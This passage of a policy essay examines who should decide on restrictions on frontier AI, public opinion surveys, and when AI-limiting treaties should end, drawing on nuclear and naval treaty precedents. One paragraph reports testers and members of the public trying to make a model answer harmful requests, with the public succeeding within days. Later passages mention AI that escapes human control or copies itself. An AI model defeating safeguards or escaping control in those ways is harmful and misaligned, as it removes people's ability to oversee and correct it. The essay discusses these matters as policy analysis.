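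The details of Amodei's plan are better evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want one weak national rule and immunity for anyone who follows it. Sacks's charge therefore looks weak against these parts of the plan, but stronger against any thresholds and waiting periods that Anthropic helps to set.

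The secret framework is at least as open to capture. On 4 August the White House discussed it with selected companies, and companies it had not invited could not see the text. Hughes describes a similar imbalance at the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, which critics say consults far more company representatives than public health advocates. When Congress writes a law, rivals and critics can at least read the bill and object.

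### Who else could decide?

Legislatures are the obvious alternative, since they can pass binding laws, force witnesses to testify and let a few members see classified evidence on behalf of the rest. But they are slow and exposed to lobbying, and the US Congress has been short of technical advice since 1995. Congress's power to overturn a decision is also limited, because since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has generally had to pass a new law, which the president can veto. A restriction that lapsed after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it would avoid this problem.

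Secrecy in one government can also hamper legislators elsewhere. Protect Democracy argues that California's legislators had to consider AI standards without being able to see the federal rules.

In the magazine *Noema* in September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. In such an assembly, members of the public chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss what they learn and vote on recommendations. They do not have to win elections, and lobbyists cannot court them in advance because nobody knows who will be chosen.

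Ireland's citizens' assembly, which had 99 members and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended making it legal. In 2018 voters chose by 66% to 34% to remove the constitutional ban. France's citizens' assembly on climate change was less influential. Its 150 members made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them.

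A randomly selected assembly can differ from the public by chance. If the public is split 55% to 45% on a question, a 150-member assembly has roughly a one-in-ten chance of starting out with most members holding the minority view. With 1,000 members the chance falls below one in a thousand, but a group that large is harder to run. Whoever chooses the expert witnesses also has a lot of influence, which is a problem when so many of the experts work for AI companies.

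An assembly that needs months to reach a decision could decide in advance how much risk the public will accept in exchange for faster progress, which is mostly a question of values. Officials would then apply that standard in emergencies, such as when a model may need to be withdrawn the same night, and a court or legislature could check whether they had followed it.

National legislatures and national assemblies do not represent foreigners. Ryan would give the countries most exposed to the risks a part in setting standards, whether or not they have frontier companies. A possible model is the fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group. In AI governance, this rule would let either group block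 a restriction, so it would suit decisions about standards better than emergency decisions.

Giving smaller countries seats might not make the rules stricter. Chatham House expects these countries to care more about getting AI than about restricting it, so they might vote for weaker limits. Someone who believes in a right to a say should accept that outcome, but someone who supports democracy only because it produces better control might not.

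### What do people say they want?

Three surveys give a rough idea of public opinion. Gallup asked Americans about a direct trade-off between speed and safety. The Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about the power to stop a dangerous product. Interviews for all three surveys ended by mid-2025, before Claude Mythos and the American interventions of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

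| Survey | Question, in shortened form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States, 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go as quickly as possible |
| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | Medians: 34% more concerned; 16% more excited; 42% both |
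| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, Britain, published 2025 | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public? | 88% important |

The British question already assumes a risk of serious harm, so it is hard to answer any other way. Gallup's is more informative because it includes a drawback, though not the one that worries Washington most, which is China taking the lead. Pew asked about daily life, so its respondents may have been thinking more about chatbots and jobs than engineered viruses.

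Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Most Americans seem to have wanted the government to keep safety rules even if that meant slower progress, but fewer than half trusted it to regulate well.

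## When should the restrictions end?

If governments lift a restriction before a mature defence exists, people face the danger unprotected. Restrictions that remain after the danger has passed needlessly deny people the technology's benefits and leave officials with powers they no longer need.

Some groups would benefit if the restrictions ended too early or too late. A company with idle chips gains from an early end, and so does a country that expects to win the race that follows. Under the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, companies whose models already exceed the training cap would gain from delay, because they could keep using those models while nobody could train a competitor. Inspectors and licensing officials would also have a reason to prefer delay, since they would lose work when the restrictions ended.

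Suppose that lifting a restriction too early would cost *E*, and that keeping it needlessly for another year would cost *K*. Lifting it is the better choice once the probability that the danger has passed is greater than

*E* / (*E* + *K*).

If *E* is 20 times *K*, a government should be about 95% sure before it lifts the restriction. A country that expects large profits from the technology may think *E* is only twice *K*, and would lift the restriction at 67%. These two governments could agree that the probability was 80% and still disagree about whether to lift it. *E* should usually be much larger than *K*, because a government that keeps a restriction too long can lift it the following year, but nobody can recall a model's files once people have downloaded them.

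Negotiators can settle some of this in advance by writing a relaxation condition into the agreement, so that the limits loosen when the members meet it. A termination condition is a relaxation condition that ends the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for suitable conditions for a cap on the computing power used to train AI. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some non-members could still catch up, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

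### What earlier treaties say

Finke surveyed the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required | Who has used the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
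| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | Open-ended | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
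| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Open-ended | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, although Finke gives the period as six months. The treaty also required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to continue it, but it did not define what should count as success. In 1995 they decided to continue it indefinitely.

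### How states have left

A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium and asked to see two more sites, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it owed only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005).

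The treaty gave the other members few ways to respond. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that each country decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify its withdrawal, and that no body checks whether it does so in good faith. A withdrawal may be valid even if the country breaks the notice rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports a general view that North Korea's withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, after a full three months, though the members never formally said so. China and Russia blocked a Security Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute.

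Iran could be the next state to leave the NPT. Its parliament was debating withdrawal in mid-November 2026 (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the chair of its national security committee said that members were ready to pass an exit law under an emergency procedure (NEWSru.co.il, *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора*, 2026). Iran could easily cite the American and Israeli attacks as the "extraordinary events" that the treaty requires a withdrawing state to name.

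The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited each superpower's missile defences so that neither could strike first and then block the other's retaliation. President Bush gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush said that the treaty dated from a very different time and hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue state missile attacks", according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. President Putin called the decision a mistake. The treaty set no test for whether its purpose had lapsed, so the United States could decide that alone.

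The Washington Naval Treaty had a stricter rule. One member's notice would end the treaty for everyone, but only after two years and not before 31 December 1936 (FCDO 1924, the British foreign ministry's copy of the text). Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936, and not at the end of the treaty's term, as Finke has it. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, confirmed that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936 and offered to use the time for negotiations.

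Japan wanted to end the ratios that allowed it fewer large warships than Britain or the United States. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, that none would, and that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy. The talks failed. While the limits still applied, Britain's navy minister asked Parliament for another $51.5 million for 1936, on top of $345 million, Time reported. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Two years' warning was useful to countries that needed several years to build a battleship, but it would be a very long time for AI.

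### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- Accuracy: members meet the condition only when they have really dealt with the risk, even if somebody tries to manipulate the result.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether members have met it, from evidence that all of them trust.
- Sovereignty: each country keeps a plausible way out if its own judgement changes.
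- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier agreement.

Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which few do now. Less worried governments would probably care more about sovereignty and precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
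|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
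| Members specify the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. In the text, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. The high rating for verifying an absence of incidents looks generous, since Finke says it can be unclear whether an AI model or its user is to blame for an incident. A few years without incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence that uncapped models were safe.

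A global project could establish common control over companies that now race one another. But if the restrictions could end only once a particular country took part, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that rates high on accuracy. It covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might not accept the estimates. Members could instead list specific problems that researchers must solve before the restrictions end, such as proving mathematically that a model will stay within safety rules.

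A practical test of a model's safeguards may be easier to agree on, but the result depends heavily on the test's design. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a model to answer ten harmful requests, and none of them got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If restrictions had been relaxed based on the first trial, they would have been relaxed while the safeguards could still be beaten.

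### Five years, and four months' notice

Finke therefore recommends imposing the restrictions first and agreeing later on the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research before they knew what to restrict. Under Finke's proposal, however, a cap on AI would already be in force while the conditions were worked out.

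The five years would give the organisation time to see how the cap affects safety research. But developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race, a problem Finke recognises in fixed time limits generally. An extension seems to need everyone's consent, so a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to lapse. Even well-meaning members might fail to agree. If each of the 33 signatories (32 NATO members and China) independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, there would be only a 72% chance that all of them accepted it. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead. A better default might be to keep the cap until that group votes to change it, although this would help anyone who gains from delay.

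Members could also leave early after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. Finke assumes that training at the cap takes roughly as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier model. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was ready in about four. The notice period matches the faster case. It is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

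The margin is thin. If the outsider needs *b* months to build, members take *s* months to notice, and the notice period is *n* months, then members are still bound by the cap for

*s* + *n* − *b* months

after the outsider is ready. With a four-month build and a two-month delay in noticing, that comes to two months. With a 12-month build, they would have six months to spare. Monitoring chip sales could help more than shortening the notice, because it would reveal the project before construction began.

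A short notice period is worse for members when the country leaving is the United States or China. The remaining members would have only four months to respond to a rival that already has its data centres. They would have even less time if the rival broke its promise to wait, as North Korea did. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

### A condition for AI that finds software flaws

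Suppose governments have agreed that only vetted defenders may use the AI models that are best at finding software flaws, and want to open them to everyone once defenders can keep up. Patches for such flaws now often wait months for a maintainer. A relaxation condition might read as follows, with invented figures:

*For 12 months in a row, patches for critical flaws reach at least 95% of the computers on an agreed list of essential systems before anyone attacks through those flaws.*

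This test is fairly accurate because it counts installed patches, not just published ones. However, it measures defences while most attackers still lack the restricted models. If patches take 20 days to reach 95% of computers and attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw, defenders pass. If the models then cut the attackers' time to two days, defenders fail as soon as the restriction ends. Governments could correct for this by giving the models to official testers and requiring patches to reach computers before the testers have a working attack.

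Inspectors could verify the 95% figure by checking a random sample of computers. If only 90% had the patch, a sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of showing 95% or more. But inspectors would need access to hospitals, banks and perhaps military networks in rival countries, and attackers could use a list of unpatched computers to choose targets. The condition would also limit sovereignty, because one country with badly maintained hospitals could keep the restrictions in place for all the others.

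The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which is not in Finke's survey, is a partial precedent. It scheduled some sanctions to end after eight years, or sooner if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The United States left the agreement before either happened. On Finke's scale, the condition for software flaws would probably rate medium on the first three tests and low on precedent.

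It would also be easy to game. A company that wanted the restrictions to end early could hide serious flaws it found until the year was over. It could also press officials to classify flaws as less than critical, or to drop old hospital equipment from the list. A government with the same aim could hide attacks on its own networks.

A state that wanted to keep the restriction could do so even more simply, by paying a criminal gang to carry out one successful attack in the eleventh month. Because the 12 months must be consecutive, the attack would restart the count, and repeating it every eleven months would keep the restriction in place indefinitely.

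Governments could allow one failed month in 12. If defenders have a 95% chance of passing each month, independently, this raises their chance of passing a given year from 54% to 88%. But if their monthly chance is only 80%, it also raises their yearly chance, from 7% to 27%. The looser rule makes a needless delay less likely and a premature ending more likely, so the choice depends on how much worse it would be to end the restrictions too early than too late.

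Relaxing the restrictions in stages would limit the harm from a mistake. Governments could first let the public use the models on the developers' servers, and close that access again if attacks increased. Only later would they allow anyone to publish the models' files, because publication can't be undone.

### Capabilities that nobody should build

Some people would never lift the limits. According to Finke, the physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks developers should never build AI above certain levels of capability. An agreement based on this view would not need a condition for relaxing the limits, so developers would have no expiry date to prepare for and no test to manipulate. The world would also not have to rely on a defence that may never arrive.

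A permanent restriction makes most sense when what it forbids has little legitimate use. That may partly explain why no country has left the Biological Weapons Convention. A permanent ban on AI that finds software flaws would be much harder to defend, because the same models help people fix those flaws. The case for permanently banning superintelligence depends on whether anyone could ever make it safe. If someone could, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits, possibly including defences against other dangers.

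Whether a restriction needs an end condition may also depend on what it limits. A cap on computing power is only a rough substitute for a limit on dangerous abilities, so members have to revise it as methods improve. Finke suggests that a direct ban, for example on AI that can copy itself without human help, might not need a condition for relaxing it. But developers may not know that a model has such an ability until they have trained it.

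A treaty without a withdrawal clause does not guarantee a permanent ban. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may still leave if the treaty's nature implies a right to do so, or in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members might count as such a change. Governments can also violate the treaty, so even people who never want to lift a ban have reason to fund defences.

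Scher and colleagues take a middle position and would halt work towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, potentially for decades. They cite a 2025 public statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that would keep a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". It defines neither condition. Evidence might at least lead to a scientific consensus, but the public could reasonably refuse even a safe superintelligence, and the ban would then never end.
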